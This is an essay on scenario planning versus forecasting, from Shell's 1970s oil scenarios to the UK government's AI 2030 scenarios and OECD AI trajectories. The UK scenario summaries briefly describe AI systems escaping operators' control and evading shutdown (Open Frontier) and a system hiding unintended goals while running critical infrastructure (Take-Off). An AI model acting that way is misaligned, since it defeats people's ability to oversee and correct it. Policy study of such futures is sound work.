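# Five-Year Scenarios as a Tool for Decisions: Methods, Evidence and Pitfalls

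## How a scenario differs from a forecast

A scenario is a coherent account of one way the future could unfold, which people use to examine a decision. A forecast is a statement of what will happen, or how likely it is, that anyone can check once the date it covers has passed. Governments, companies and armed forces use both, and artificial intelligence (AI) is now a common subject of each.

Scenarios and forecasts are easy to confuse because both describe the future and tend to include a date. A reader may believe that a scenario written to test a plan will come true, or may dismiss it as unlikely even though the plan needed to survive that unlikely event.

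### One question in four forms

Take the question of whether AI will have pushed large numbers of Americans out of work by 2031. One way to measure this is the labour force participation rate, the share of people aged 16 or over who have a job or are looking for one. It was about 62.5% in 2025.

An answer in the form of a forecast might be that there is a 10% chance (an invented figure) that the participation rate will average less than 60% in 2031. This forecast gives a quantity, a threshold and a date, so it can be checked against official statistics early in 2032. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) includes real forecasts of this kind for 2030. The median expert on its panel of 339 expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by that year.

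A projection is what follows if stated trends and assumptions hold. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which provides budget and economic estimates to the US Congress, regularly projects the next ten years on the assumption that tax and spending laws generally stay the same. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects that the labor force participation rate will slip from 62.5% in 2025 to 61.9% in 2036 as the make-up of the population changes, which implies roughly 62% in 2031. Nobody expects Congress to leave the law unchanged for ten years. When Congress passes a new law, the assumption no longer holds, but that does not, strictly speaking, make the projection wrong. Projections can become outdated quickly. CBO (2026) reported in February that a single 2025 act had added $4.7 trillion to the deficits it projected in January 2025. Still, CBO (2026) aims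 for the middle of the range of likely outcomes under current law, so readers can understandably take its economic projections as forecasts.

A conditional forecast is the probability of one event given that another has happened. For example, if AI systems surpass people at most mental and physical tasks by the end of 2030, there is a 50% chance that the participation rate will average less than 59% in 2031. This figure is invented, but it is close to what economists believe. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress to economists and several other groups, and asked what the economy would look like in each case. Under rapid progress, the median economist expected a participation rate of 59.1% in 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study, which has the same title. One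 percentage point is about 2.76 million people, so the drop from 2025 equals nearly ten million people, though not all of it is due to AI.

The economists gave rapid progress a 14% chance, so the condition probably won't be met, and nobody will find out whether 59.1% was a good answer. The "if" lets the researchers separate disagreement about how fast AI will improve from disagreement about what very capable AI would do to the economy, which are usually mixed together. The experts' disagreement about the long run was mainly about the economic effects.

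Here is the same question as a scenario. By 2029 software agents handle most routine office work in American banks and insurance companies. Managers check less and less of it, because checking costs more than the errors. Most firms stop hiring instead of announcing mass lay-offs. People in their fifties retire early, graduates give up looking for work, and in 2031 the participation rate falls below 58%. The government's retraining courses are full, but the jobs they prepare people for are disappearing too.

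The 58% in that story is an illustrative detail. The story's author claims only that the events are consistent with each other and could happen. The retraining is the part that matters for a decision. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, 71.8% of economists supported a retraining programme, and a minister who is about to fund one can ask what it would achieve in a world like this. The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) includes a similar scenario, "Transformation Economy", for officials to test their policies against. Karger and colleagues also call their three descriptions of AI progress scenarios, but they use them as conditions for forecasts.

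### Scoring a forecast

The most widely used score for probabilities is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it adds up two squared errors, one for each possible answer, where the answer that came true counts as 1 and the other as 0. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, give the example of a forecaster who puts 90% on an event, and so 10% on its not happening. If the event happens, the score is

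(0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02

and if it does not,

(0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

Zero is the best possible score and 2 is the worst. Someone who says 50% every time gets 0.5 whatever happens.

The rule also rewards honesty. Suppose a forecaster believes 70% but says 90% to sound decisive. The score this person should expect is 0.7 × 0.02 + 0.3 × 1.62 = 0.5, which is no better than saying 50%. Saying 70% brings the expected score down to 0.42, and no other answer does better. (In general, someone who believes p and says q should expect 2p(1 − q)² + 2(1 − p)q², which is lowest when q = p.)

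It takes an average over many questions to tell a forecaster's skill from luck. Events that a good forecaster puts at 90% fail to happen one time in ten, so a single score of 1.62 may just be bad luck. Mellers and colleagues studied forecasts on 199 questions about world politics in a tournament that ran over two years. The questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Even over such short spans, forecasts were more accurate closer to the event. An elite group, picked by the researchers for its accuracy in the first year, averaged 0.25 on forecasts from the first week of a question and 0.07 on forecasts from the last week. A forecast made in 2026 about 2031 lies far outside that record, and its author will wait five years for the score.

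None of this works for scenarios. The formula requires a probability, and many scenario writers give none; the Government Office for Science deliberately left likelihoods out. The formula also requires a list of outcomes of which exactly one will happen, but parts of several scenarios can come true together. The real 2031 could combine the office agents of one story with the strict regulation of another, and neither could then be scored as the one that happened.

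Individual claims within a scenario can be checked against events. *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) compares real events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario of very fast AI progress published in 2025, and estimates that actual progress has been about 70–90% as fast as the scenario described. This comparison tests the scenario's dates but doesn't show whether reading it helped anyone make a better decision.

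A scenario can still be bad, for example because it contradicts itself or doesn't change any decisions. But because scenarios aren't scored as forecasts are, a careless scenario writer can carry on for decades without anyone being able to show that the work is poor.

### Risk and deep uncertainty

People usually choose scenarios over forecasts because some questions do not have probabilities worth scoring. Under risk, people know what could happen and can assign probabilities that others will mostly accept. For instance, CBO estimates about a two-thirds chance that the US economy will grow by between 0.5% and 3.9% in 2026. Other economists may dispute the exact range, but theirs would be similar.

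Under deep uncertainty, people do not know, or cannot agree on, the probabilities of outcomes or even their full range. Unemployment around 2031 is an example. CBO's *By the Numbers* (2026) projects that it will average 4.2% from 2031 to 2036. Wladawsky-Berger (2026) reports that the economists in the survey expected 6% in 2030 if AI progress is rapid. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that AI could push it to 10–20% within five years. These people can all read the same employment statistics, but they disagree about whether AI will behave like earlier technologies, and the statistics so far do not settle that.

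The data that would resolve uncertainty of this kind will not arrive before someone has to decide. The Government Office for Science goes further and says that more data and calculation cannot resolve it. Taken literally, that is too strong, because by 2031 the data will show what unemployment is in 2031.

People can still give probabilities under deep uncertainty, as the economists did when asked. Their 80% range for US growth in 2050 after rapid AI progress ran from 1% to 7% a year. At 1%, the economy would grow more slowly than CBO projects for the 2030s, and at 7% it would double every ten years. People have argued for almost as long as scenarios have existed about whether such a wide range helps with a decision or only makes a guess look like a measurement.

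### Where the word came from

The practice began with Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California. *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?* (Millett, 2009) dates it to the 1950s, when Kahn described alternative paths to a nuclear war with the Soviet Union and convinced the US Air Force that different sequences of events could lead to very different outcomes. *The man who saw the future*, published in strategy+business, dates the first of these stories to the late 1940s. It credits the name to Leo Rosten, one of the people Kahn knew in the film industry, where a scenario was the outline of a plot.

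Kahn, who founded the Hudson Institute in the 1960s, saw no value in probabilities. The institute's *The Use of Scenarios* describes a scenario as a "hypothetical sequence of events" and says it is not a predictive device. The institute wanted scenarios to be plausible, but warned writers not to keep to the most plausible events, because events regularly unfold in ways that nobody would have believed beforehand.

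Ian Wilson of General Electric and Pierre Wack of the oil company Shell then took the method into business. By Millett's account they changed it on the way, describing alternative end states where Kahn had traced the steps. They also split over probabilities. Wilson's team attached them to its four pictures of the American consumer market in 1980, while Wack refused to have them. (Wilson later came round to Wack's side.)

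### Why five years

Many decisions take about five years to show results. Some economists in the Forecasting Research Institute's survey pointed out that power plants and data centres take many years to build, and that businesses then need time to fit new tools into their work. Laws can also take years to have their full effect. CBO expects the 2025 budget act to lift demand in 2026 and, after that boost fades, to keep supporting growth in 2027 and 2028 through its effects on investment and labour supply. A law that creates a new regulator takes even longer, because the regulator has to hire staff, write rules and defend them in court.

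Some of the economists noted that productivity gains from electricity, cars and personal computers came decades after these technologies were in widespread use. If AI spreads at anything like that speed, much of the software in ordinary offices in 2031 will be developed from products that firms are buying now, which planners can already examine.

Yet the technology itself can change enormously in five years. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures the length of the software tasks that a model completes in half of its attempts, where length is the time a task takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that this length had doubled about every seven months for six years. Five more years at that rate would multiply it by about 380, enough for AI to do many software tasks that take a person a month. Growth has since sped up. According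 to the Government Office for Science, the length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, doubling about every three months.

Forecasters have had trouble keeping up with AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected models to manage 3.4-hour tasks with 80% success by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR reported a model at 3.1 hours. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were reporting in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the models were also getting harder to measure.

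A one-year budget involves much less of this. Over twelve months an organisation mostly keeps the staff, buildings and contracts it has, and the budget divides money among them. A forecast with a margin of error is usually enough, even if the margin is wide. CBO's two-thirds range for unemployment in 2026, for example, runs from 3.9% to 5.4%. In a thirty-year energy scenario, nearly everything can change. Most of the cars and many of the power stations now in use will be gone, and today's products are a poor guide to what will replace them, so the writer has to rely on things that change slowly, such as population and geology.

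A scenario need not look exactly five years ahead. Wack (1985) recalled in *Scenarios* that Shell's planning system of the 1960s looked six years ahead. The company found this too short for oil projects, so it began to study the year 2000. With AI, the horizon can instead be too long. In 2023 the Government Office for Science wrote a set of scenarios for 2030, and by 2026 it had to update them.

Someone who writes a story about 2031 may be making a prediction, a warning or a recommendation, and readers often confuse these. A prediction is what the writer expects. A warning describes something the writer hopes to prevent, so if it works, it later looks like a failed prediction. A recommendation is advice on what to do, which CBO, for example, does not give. People who work with scenarios also disagree about what they are for and how to write them. Some want to change how managers think, while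 others want to test a plan against several futures. Some think one detailed story works best, and others think scenarios are not much use without probabilities.

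## The view that scenarios should change how managers think

Pierre Wack, who led Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s and refused to attach probabilities to scenarios, believed that a scenario succeeds when it changes how managers see their business. He argued for this view in two articles in 1985, after he had retired.

Wack thought forecasts were dangerous because they are often right. Forecasters usually assume that tomorrow will be much like today. Most of the time it is, so managers come to rely on forecasts, which then fail in a major shift, just when managers need them. His example was the best-known forecasters of the American economy, who did well in more than half of the years after 1970 but made large errors four times. In the summer of 1981, the median of five prominent forecasts was that the economy would grow by 2.1% in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8%.

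Wack thought part of the problem lay with the person reading the forecast, so better forecasters would not solve it. Every manager has a mental model of how the business works and considers only the options that make sense within it. At Shell around 1970, the model was roughly that demand for oil always grows, so the company should find more oil, build refineries, order tankers and expand. A manager who believes this can find a report about a coming shortage interesting and still order the tankers. After Shell's managers had disregarded several sets of his scenarios, Wack concluded that planners should try to change the model itself.

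### Four scenarios that helped nobody decide

In 1965, Shell introduced a six-year planning system that covered every step from the oil well to the petrol station. It set out the first year in detail and the next five in outline, and assumed steady growth. In a later study of the year 2000, Shell concluded that this growth could not continue and that power in the oil market would pass from buyers to sellers. The company asked a dozen of its largest businesses to experiment with looking 15 years ahead.

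Wack was working for Shell's French subsidiary, which faced two obvious uncertainties. Natural gas, the only fuel that could compete with oil, might be plentiful or scarce. And France, which favoured its own oil companies, might or might not have to open its market to comply with European policy. Combining these outcomes gave four scenarios.

The exercise was a disappointment. Writing up each of the four scenarios in the detail of a normal Shell plan would have almost quadrupled the work. Each scenario also suggested an obvious strategy, but the strategies conflicted, and managers still didn't know which scenario would occur.

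Much the same happened in London in 1971, when Wack's team gave Shell's top management four scenarios for the oil business. In the first, growth continued as the old planning system had assumed. In the second, the governments of oil-producing countries tripled their tax take in 1975. In the third, the economy grew at half the rate, and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power took business from oil. The scenarios covered a wide range and each was consistent, but the managers could not use them.

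These managers regularly decided whether to risk $5 million or $50 million on drilling for oil that might not be there, but for those decisions they had geological theory, similar rock formations to compare and familiar ways to spread the risk. The scenarios presented uncertainties but gave them no way to reason about them. Wack called scenarios of this kind "first-generation". He thought planners had to write them to learn how the system worked, and then write "decision scenarios", which show managers what is already settled, what is still open and how both affect their choices.

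### Rain on the upper Ganges

Wack looked for predetermined elements, which are things that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. If heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, it will flood Rishikesh within two days, Allahabad three or four days later, and Benares two days after that. Someone in Benares who hears about the rain has about a week to prepare. The ageing of the American population, which pulls down the projected participation rate for 2031, is similar because everyone who will be 65 that year is already 60.

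Shell's planners looked for the equivalent in oil. They went through the producing countries one by one, asking how much oil each had and how much money it could usefully spend. Iran had plenty to spend money on, but the planners expected its reserves to start falling after about five years, when it would do better to raise prices than to pump more. Saudi Arabia had the reserves, but the oil companies' plans depended on it producing 20 million barrels a day by 1985. That would earn far more than its government could sensibly spend, and the surplus would lose value in the bank while oil in the ground kept its value. Wack's team concluded that no country had both enough oil to meet the expected demand and a good reason to sell it.

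Demand, meanwhile, was growing faster. American natural gas production had stopped growing, so extra energy had to come from imported oil, and Japan's demand for oil was rising by about 20% a year. By 1973 the planners regarded a disruption with much higher prices as predetermined. The remaining critical uncertainties, meaning factors that matter greatly to a decision but whose outcome is unknown, were when the disruption would come, how far prices would rise and how governments would react.

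Wack's comparison with the Ganges makes this kind of prediction sound safer than it was, because a Saudi oil minister can change his mind, while water has to run downhill. A planner who calls a political event predetermined is forecasting it with a probability close to 100%, and that forecast can be wrong like any other. Wack warned that studies of the future go wrong through poor observation more often than through poor reasoning. This is good advice, but it doesn't tell a planner how to distinguish a predetermined element from a strong opinion before the event.

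### Three miracles

In September 1972 the team presented Shell's top management with two families of scenarios. In the A family, oil supply was disrupted around 1975, when producers and companies were due to renegotiate their price agreement. In one of its three scenarios private companies dealt with the problem, in another governments stepped in, and in the third nobody solved it and there was an energy crisis.

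In the B family of scenarios there was enough energy, which Wack did not expect to happen. He included these scenarios because many managers already believed something like them, and he wanted to show what else they would have to believe. B1 needed about ten years of low growth, which no government would willingly accept. B2 assumed that producers and consumers would all act with great foresight, and Wack called it totally artificial.

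B3 was the "three miracles" scenario, in which oil production simply kept up with demand. The first miracle was geological. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding the necessary reserves at 30% in each oil province taken separately. But the scenario needed success in all of them at once. With only three provinces, and if success in one told you nothing about the others, the chance would be

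0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

or under 3%, and it falls further with every province added. (The multiplication is only an illustration, since Wack just called the combined chance very small.) The second miracle was that producing countries would happily use up their oil whenever consumers wanted it. The third was that a world without any spare production capacity would never need it, because there would be no wars in the region, no accidents and no unexpected peaks in demand.

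This got the managers' attention. B3 started from their own view and let them see how much it depended on luck, whereas a forecast of a shortage would have required them to accept the planners' view over their own. Although Wack disliked probabilities, he was using one here. Top management decided to extend scenario planning to the central offices and larger operating companies, and to warn the governments of the main oil-consuming countries.

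The team then presented the scenarios in long meetings to the next level of managers, who seemed appreciative. Over the following months, however, Wack found that no more than a third of Shell's critical decision centres were acting on them. The rest had been interested but carried on as before. Wack compared this to pouring water on a stone, and from then on he judged scenarios by whether they changed how managers thought.

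In 1973 the team therefore dropped the B family and made the disruption its surprise-free scenario. It told managers in exploration and production that they were about to lose most of their concessions. It also warned those in refining and marketing that their industry was about to become a low-growth one, in which a year or two of rising demand would no longer make up for building a refinery too early.

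Many managers were still reluctant to stop expanding in the middle of an economic boom. The team added two "phantom" scenarios for them, in which the disruption came 5 or 15 years late. A new oil facility typically took 5 years to bring into service and 15 to pay for. The team used the phantoms to measure regret, meaning how much worse off Shell would be if it prepared for a disruption that did not come than if it had kept expanding. Sceptical managers could then consider the cost of preparing unnecessarily without first having to agree that a disruption was coming.

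In October 1973 Arab producers imposed an oil embargo, and prices quadrupled. Any managers who still had doubts, Wack wrote, soon became believers.

### The two-by-two method

Many people now learn a version of scenario planning that looks a lot like the French exercise Wack gave up on. *Living in the Futures* (Wilkinson and Kupers, 2013), a history of the Shell scenarios by a former member of the scenario team and a former Shell executive, traces this version's popularity to Peter Schwartz. He ran Shell's scenario team in the early 1980s and then promoted the method at Global Business Network, a consulting firm.

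A group lists the forces that could affect its decision, picks the two that seem most important and most uncertain, and gives each two opposite outcomes. The group then writes a story for each of the four combinations of outcomes. Here is an invented example for a college deciding which courses to offer in 2031.

| | Light regulation of AI | Strict regulation of AI |
|---|---|---|
| **AI does most office work** | Replace office courses with care work and trades | Train people to check and certify AI's work |
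| **AI mostly assists office staff** | Teach office staff to use AI tools | Keep most of today's courses |

A group can fill in this table in an afternoon, and doing so may well stop people from arguing as if only one future were possible. But Wack's complaint about the French scenarios applies here too. Each of the four boxes leads to an obvious course list, but the lists are incompatible, so the head of the college still has to guess which one to choose.

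Wack would also have objected that the table contains only uncertainties. The number of 18-year-olds in the area in 2031 is largely settled, and could matter more to the college than either axis. The table also treats the two factors as independent. If AI took over most office work, voters might demand strict rules, and the top left box would not last long. Wack's team studied the producing countries to rule out combinations like this that could not happen. The method also usually gives each box the same weight, while Wack wrote the whole B family to show managers that it would not work.

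Still, Wack said it was almost impossible to go straight to decision scenarios without first developing a simpler set. The two-by-two is a reasonable first draft, but it becomes a problem when a group treats the four stories as the finished product.

Four may also be too many. Wack later called the six scenarios of 1972 far too many and regretted that they had no proper names. In his second article he recalled a futurist presenting another six, which he found beautifully written but "impenetrable". According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Shell commonly used three by the mid-1970s, but this tempted managers to treat the middle one as the best guess. Two became the norm from 1989.

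### A faster process

Scenario work that tries to change managers' assumptions takes a lot of their time. Joseph Jaworski, who led Shell's scenario team in the 1990s, spent his first six months on more than 100 interviews with Shell executives, each lasting three or four hours. Few companies would pay for that today. *A Faster Way to Build Future Scenarios* (Ramírez, Lang and colleagues, 2026) describes a shorter process that keeps Wack's aim.

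The method starts from the "ghost scenario", the usually unwritten future that a company's current strategy assumes. Planners list its assumptions, senior managers choose the few that matter most, and the new scenarios challenge those. Generative AI helps with the research and drafts the stories.

Fazer, a Finnish food company, first asked what it would do if sales volumes fell by more than 10%, but its planners found such questions too focused on the company itself. They interviewed senior managers and listed 15 assumptions common in the business, many of them about the supply of raw materials. In March 2024, 20 senior staff worked on eight of these in a two-day workshop. Fazer had about half a dozen scenarios within two months of starting the process. In one, measures against climate change fail and the crops Fazer depends on suffer badly. Managers who had thought of climate change mainly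 as a matter of cutting emissions were now looking at projections of where those crops would grow.

Unum Limited, a British insurer that sells income protection and other cover through employers, began its scenario work in January 2025 and had its scenarios by March. Its executives had assumed that AI would disrupt employment only moderately. At a one-day workshop, groups received cards with opposite claims, such as that AI creates highly skilled jobs or that it displaces workers on a large scale, and worked out how each could come true by 2040. The final scenarios covered whether AI mainly replaces or creates jobs and how far the government intervenes in the labour market. There were four scenarios, including the ghost scenario.

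Unum's two questions and four scenarios closely resemble a two-by-two, but Unum chose its questions by looking for what its own plan relied on. Unum sold insurance through employers, so it would have a serious problem if far fewer people worked as employees. Its executives therefore had a reason to care about the answer.

Ramírez and colleagues estimate that generative AI cut the time needed to produce the written stories and videos by 50% at Fazer and 40% at Unum. Two of the four authors work at these companies. The estimates cover only this production work, and they count as saved some time that nobody would have spent, because the companies would not have made videos without AI. AI models have improved a lot since early 2025, and drafting is probably much faster now.

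Wack thought managers had to rebuild their picture of the world themselves, using good material from planners, and that this was harder than drafting the scenarios. Both companies' approaches fit his view, since they kept people in the workshops and used AI mostly before and after them. A company that also let AI pick the assumptions and write the challenges could finish in a day without changing how its managers think. The article describes livelier discussions and new ideas, but does not show that either company made a better decision. Unum's strategy runs to 2030, so it is still early to judge its results.

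### What Shell gained

It matters a lot whether the method worked at Shell. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, a US government report of about 2003 estimated that 85% of the scenario studies it surveyed were based on or derived from Shell's process. Shell (2013) credits its 1973 scenarios with establishing its reputation for scenario planning.

In September 1972 the A scenarios put the disruption about three years away, but it came after 13 months. This error hardly matters for some decisions. A refinery started in 1972 would have opened after the disruption in either case, so a manager who believed the scenario would have been right to cancel it. But two years is a large error for decisions about how much oil to store or what contracts to sign for 1974. By 1973 Wack's team had stopped naming a date, which made the scenarios harder to prove wrong and less useful for decisions about storage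 and contracts.

Wack was also judging his own work 12 years later, when everyone knew how things had turned out. His figure of one third is more believable than most of his account because it counts against him. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2026) are harsher, writing in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick* that Shell ignored its early scenarios because a small group of planners in London had developed them without involving enough top leaders. Wack's remark about October 1973 suggests that the embargo convinced the doubters. If so, it is hard to tell how much of what Shell did next was due to the scenarios, because any oil company would have changed its plans when prices quadrupled.

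The best-known version of the Shell story is about financial success, but scenario planning can't have contributed much to a rise that was complete by the 1973 crisis. Paltschik (2023), for instance, writes that by then Shell had risen from seventh to second among the seven big oil companies, and to first in profitability. By Wack's account, Shell tried scenario planning as an experiment in 1971 and recommended it to the whole group only in 1973.

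*How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies* (Fosbrook, 2017), a doctoral thesis in the history of science and technology, calls the link between the scenarios and Shell's strategy or profits questionable and traces how the story spread. Two early published accounts by Shell insiders, from 1979 and 1980, present scenarios as an ordinary business tool and do not mention Wack. The picture of him as a mystic who taught executives to see came largely from Art Kleiner, a business journalist. Kleiner wrote an admiring article in 1989, ghostwrote Schwartz's book on scenarios, wrote the 2003 profile of Wack in *strategy+business*, and belonged to Global Business Network, which sold scenarios to companies. Many of the books and articles that seem to confirm the story therefore go back to the same few people, some of whom had a commercial interest, though this does not show that the story is false.

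Turnbull (2022), in 'No Solution to the Immediate Crisis', applauds Fosbrook's scepticism but argues that the scenarios did influence the company. His evidence comes from Wack's papers and British government archives. After the planners presented the crisis scenario, Shell's leaders decided to warn the governments of oil-consuming countries. The planners wrote a report, known as the Pink Book, arguing that these countries should waste less energy to show producers that they had alternatives. In October 1973, shortly before the embargo, Wack and his colleagues were visiting governments to make this case.

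I find it hard to explain that without a real change in thinking.

Shell was urging its customers to buy less oil, which makes no sense to someone who believes an oil company's job is to expand. Turnbull attributes this to Shell's fear that governments would otherwise take control of the industry. There is stronger evidence for what Shell told governments than for what it built or earned, and part of the evidence is Wack's own later recollection.

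Turnbull notes that other oil companies besides Shell warned governments about shortages. Andersson (2021), in *Ghost in a Shell*, mentions a study in which BP foresaw in 1967 that OPEC, the organisation of oil-exporting countries, might restrict supply. If rivals reached similar conclusions without Wack's scenarios, the scenarios at most made Shell's managers take the danger more seriously. Testing that would mean comparing the investments of Shell and its rivals before and after 1972. Burt (2010), in *Revisiting and extending our understanding of Pierre Wack's the gentle art*, found little empirical research on Wack's contribution, although researchers cite his articles constantly.

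Later scenarios had mixed results at Shell. Top management largely ignored them in the 1980s, according to Wilkinson and Kupers, and the company came close to ending the practice at least three times. Even the admiring profile in strategy+business acknowledges that Shell often seemed to ignore its scenarios' warnings and made some extremely costly investments that failed. Wilkinson and Kupers reply that the scenarios were never meant to predict, and that they let managers discuss awkward possibilities without taking sides. Jefferson, who worked on the Shell scenarios in the 1970s, makes the similarly modest claim in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022) that scenarios can help to highlight opportunities and challenges. Both claims are plausible, but they are more modest than the one that made Wack famous.

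Andersson raises the different problem that planners who change how managers think also choose what they should think instead. She argues that Shell's scenarios repeatedly contrasted an attractive world of free markets with a grim one of government control, and so encouraged managers and governments to see big oil companies as guardians of stability. She found almost nothing in the scenario archive about the environmental effects of burning fossil fuels, and concludes that the planners did not use scenarios to discuss carbon dioxide in the atmosphere until the late 1980s. Carbon dioxide already in the air has effects still to come, so for an oil company it was one of the closest parallels to rain on the upper Ganges, which makes later floods downstream predictable.

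## The view that scenarios should test a plan against several futures

Wack judged a scenario by its effect on the manager who read it. Other planners start with a plan, such as a draft law or a contract for new software, and stress-test it against several futures. They want to learn what would make the plan fail before it is too late to change it. They don't have to believe in any of the futures or see their organisation differently afterwards.

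The UK Government Office for Science published five AI scenarios in June 2026 because it wanted every department to test its policies against the same futures. Otherwise, one ministry might budget for an AI boom while another prepares for mass unemployment, without either noticing the conflict.

### From 32 combinations to five scenarios

The office wrote its first set in 2023 for Britain's AI Safety Summit that November, with advice from more than 70 experts. It began with five critical uncertainties: how capable AI becomes, who owns and can access it, how safe it is, how widely people use it, and how far countries cooperate. For each one it described two extreme but plausible outcomes for 2030. Picking one outcome for every uncertainty gives the outline of a scenario, so there are 2⁵ = 32 possible outlines, compared with four in a two-by-two.

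Many of the 32 combinations make no sense, and no department would test a policy against all of them. The office narrowed them down with morphological analysis, which compares outcomes in pairs and rejects any combination containing two that cannot occur together. Five uncertainties with two outcomes each give 40 pairs to check. Each pair the experts reject rules out eight combinations, because the other three uncertainties have 2³ = 8 possible sets of outcomes.

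This saves a lot of work, but one bad judgement can rule out a quarter of the possible futures. If the experts had made the sensible-sounding judgement that people would never widely use unsafe AI, they would have excluded a future like Take-Off, one of the office's 2026 scenarios, in which companies and governments adopt dangerous systems because they fear falling behind.

The checks left 13 combinations, and experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative. The Government Office for Science's *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) describes these five, which range from "AI Disappoints" to "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge". In the latter, one system may have become too general for anyone to test properly.

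For the 2026 revision, the office kept the method and most of the uncertainties. It separated job losses from adoption, because people can use AI widely without losing their jobs to it, which gave it six uncertainties, each on a scale from 1 to 5. These allow 5⁶ = 15,625 combinations, but the office could start from its 2023 scenarios. Four of the five new scenarios descend from those, and the office added the fifth, Augmented Growth, to balance risks with opportunities. The 2026 set therefore still depends heavily on votes that experts cast about a year after ChatGPT's release.

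### Five versions of 2030

| Scenario | Capability | Distribution and access | Security | Adoption | Labour displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

The ends of each scale mark the limits of what the office finds plausible for 2030, so even AI that scores 1 for capability would be much better than the AI of mid-2026.

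In Slow Burn, AI progress slows after 2028, and a fall in the value of AI companies holds back the economy for a while. Most organisations give AI limited access and autonomy, and the jobs that disappear are mainly junior and routine ones. In Open Frontier, AI is no more capable than in Slow Burn, but models that anyone can download have nearly caught up with the best private ones, which benefits both small businesses and criminals. Occasionally an AI system escapes its operators' control and evades attempts to shut it down.

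Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability score. In both, AI can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take an experienced person a month. In Augmented Growth, people stay involved in most tasks because of law, custom and a shortage of computing power. Unemployment is stable and wages rise. In Transformation Economy, firms automate whole roles, only half of the people who lose their jobs find new ones, and much of the profit goes abroad. A department that looked only at forecasts of AI capability could not tell these two futures apart.

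Take-Off is the most extreme scenario. From 2029, AI outperforms experts at virtually all mental tasks. The United States and China are in an arms race, and training has given the leading system goals that its developers never intended. It hides these goals while running critical systems.

To stress-test a policy, a department asks what in each scenario would help or hinder the policy, who would gain or lose, and what the department would have to start, stop or change now. Actions that come up in several scenarios get priority. The office also suggests adding sudden shocks, or picking a desirable future and working backwards to the steps that lead there, which it calls backcasting.

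The Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own work. It assumed that AI would be highly capable, because it saw the open question for health care as how the system will use AI, and kept only Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off. It then interviewed clinicians, regulators and others about whether the results were believable. The assumption is reasonable given how fast AI has improved. But the department left out Slow Burn, where adoption is low and the systems still need regular human help, and a hospital plan that relies on savings from AI would most obviously fail in that scenario.

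### What the office left out on purpose

The scenarios contain no new policy from the UK government. If a scenario already included strict British rules on AI, a department could not use it to find out what such rules would achieve. Leaving out new policy makes the futures look worse than the real one probably will. The office admitted in its first report that it is implausible for the government to do nothing until 2030, and it deliberately wrote no scenario that was largely favourable.

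Augmented Growth doesn't quite follow this rule. Its high security score depends partly on safety standards agreed among allies, including the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain. A department couldn't use this scenario to test whether Britain should join such an agreement, because the scenario assumes that it already has.

The office also gives no likelihoods, which it puts outside the scope of the work. Parts of several scenarios can come true together, so a 20% chance of Slow Burn would be hard to interpret. Leaving out likelihoods may also have a practical advantage, because a busy official who sees "5%" next to Take-Off may well skip it.

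The office still judges likelihood, but in words. In its findings, it expects a few companies to keep dominating the most advanced AI. This implies that it finds Open Frontier, the scenario where many companies and countries compete, less likely, but it does not say by how much.

The office acknowledges several limits that could matter to a user. The scenarios include relatively little about social effects such as loneliness or the quality of work. Shortages of energy and computing power could hold AI back in more futures than the scenarios suggest. In the scenarios, more capable AI also generally leads to more adoption, although distrust or legal obstacles could keep people from using very capable systems. No row in the table combines a capability above 1 with an adoption below 4. A department whose plan depends on public trust would have to write its own scenario in which distrust limits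 the use of capable AI.

### Two other sets of futures

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) varied only the technology in its scenarios. In *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026) describe futures in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They score each future on nine abilities, from language to robotics, and estimate the length of software tasks that AI could complete half of the time by mid-2030.

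| Trajectory | Assumption about task length | Software tasks by mid-2030 |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Levels off at double the current length | 4 hours |
| Slows | Each doubling takes 30% longer | 2 days |
| Continues | Keeps doubling at the current rate | 24 days |
| Accelerates | Each doubling comes 10% faster | More than a month |

Each trajectory also has two variants in which abilities develop unevenly, such as "Forgetful AI", which reasons well but hardly learns anything after its release. Hobbs and colleagues assign no probabilities. The experts they consulted expected something between slower and continued progress, but thought a much wider range was plausible.

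These trajectories are based on evidence up to October 2025, and the low end was soon out of date. According to the UK office's figures, AI could already complete 12-hour software tasks in February 2026, the month the paper came out. Progress could still stall, but at a higher level than the paper describes.

The OECD scenarios leave out who uses AI and what happens to jobs, so they are a poor test of a welfare policy until someone adds assumptions about both. But any country can add its own, and the trajectories are easier to check against events than a description of a whole society would be.

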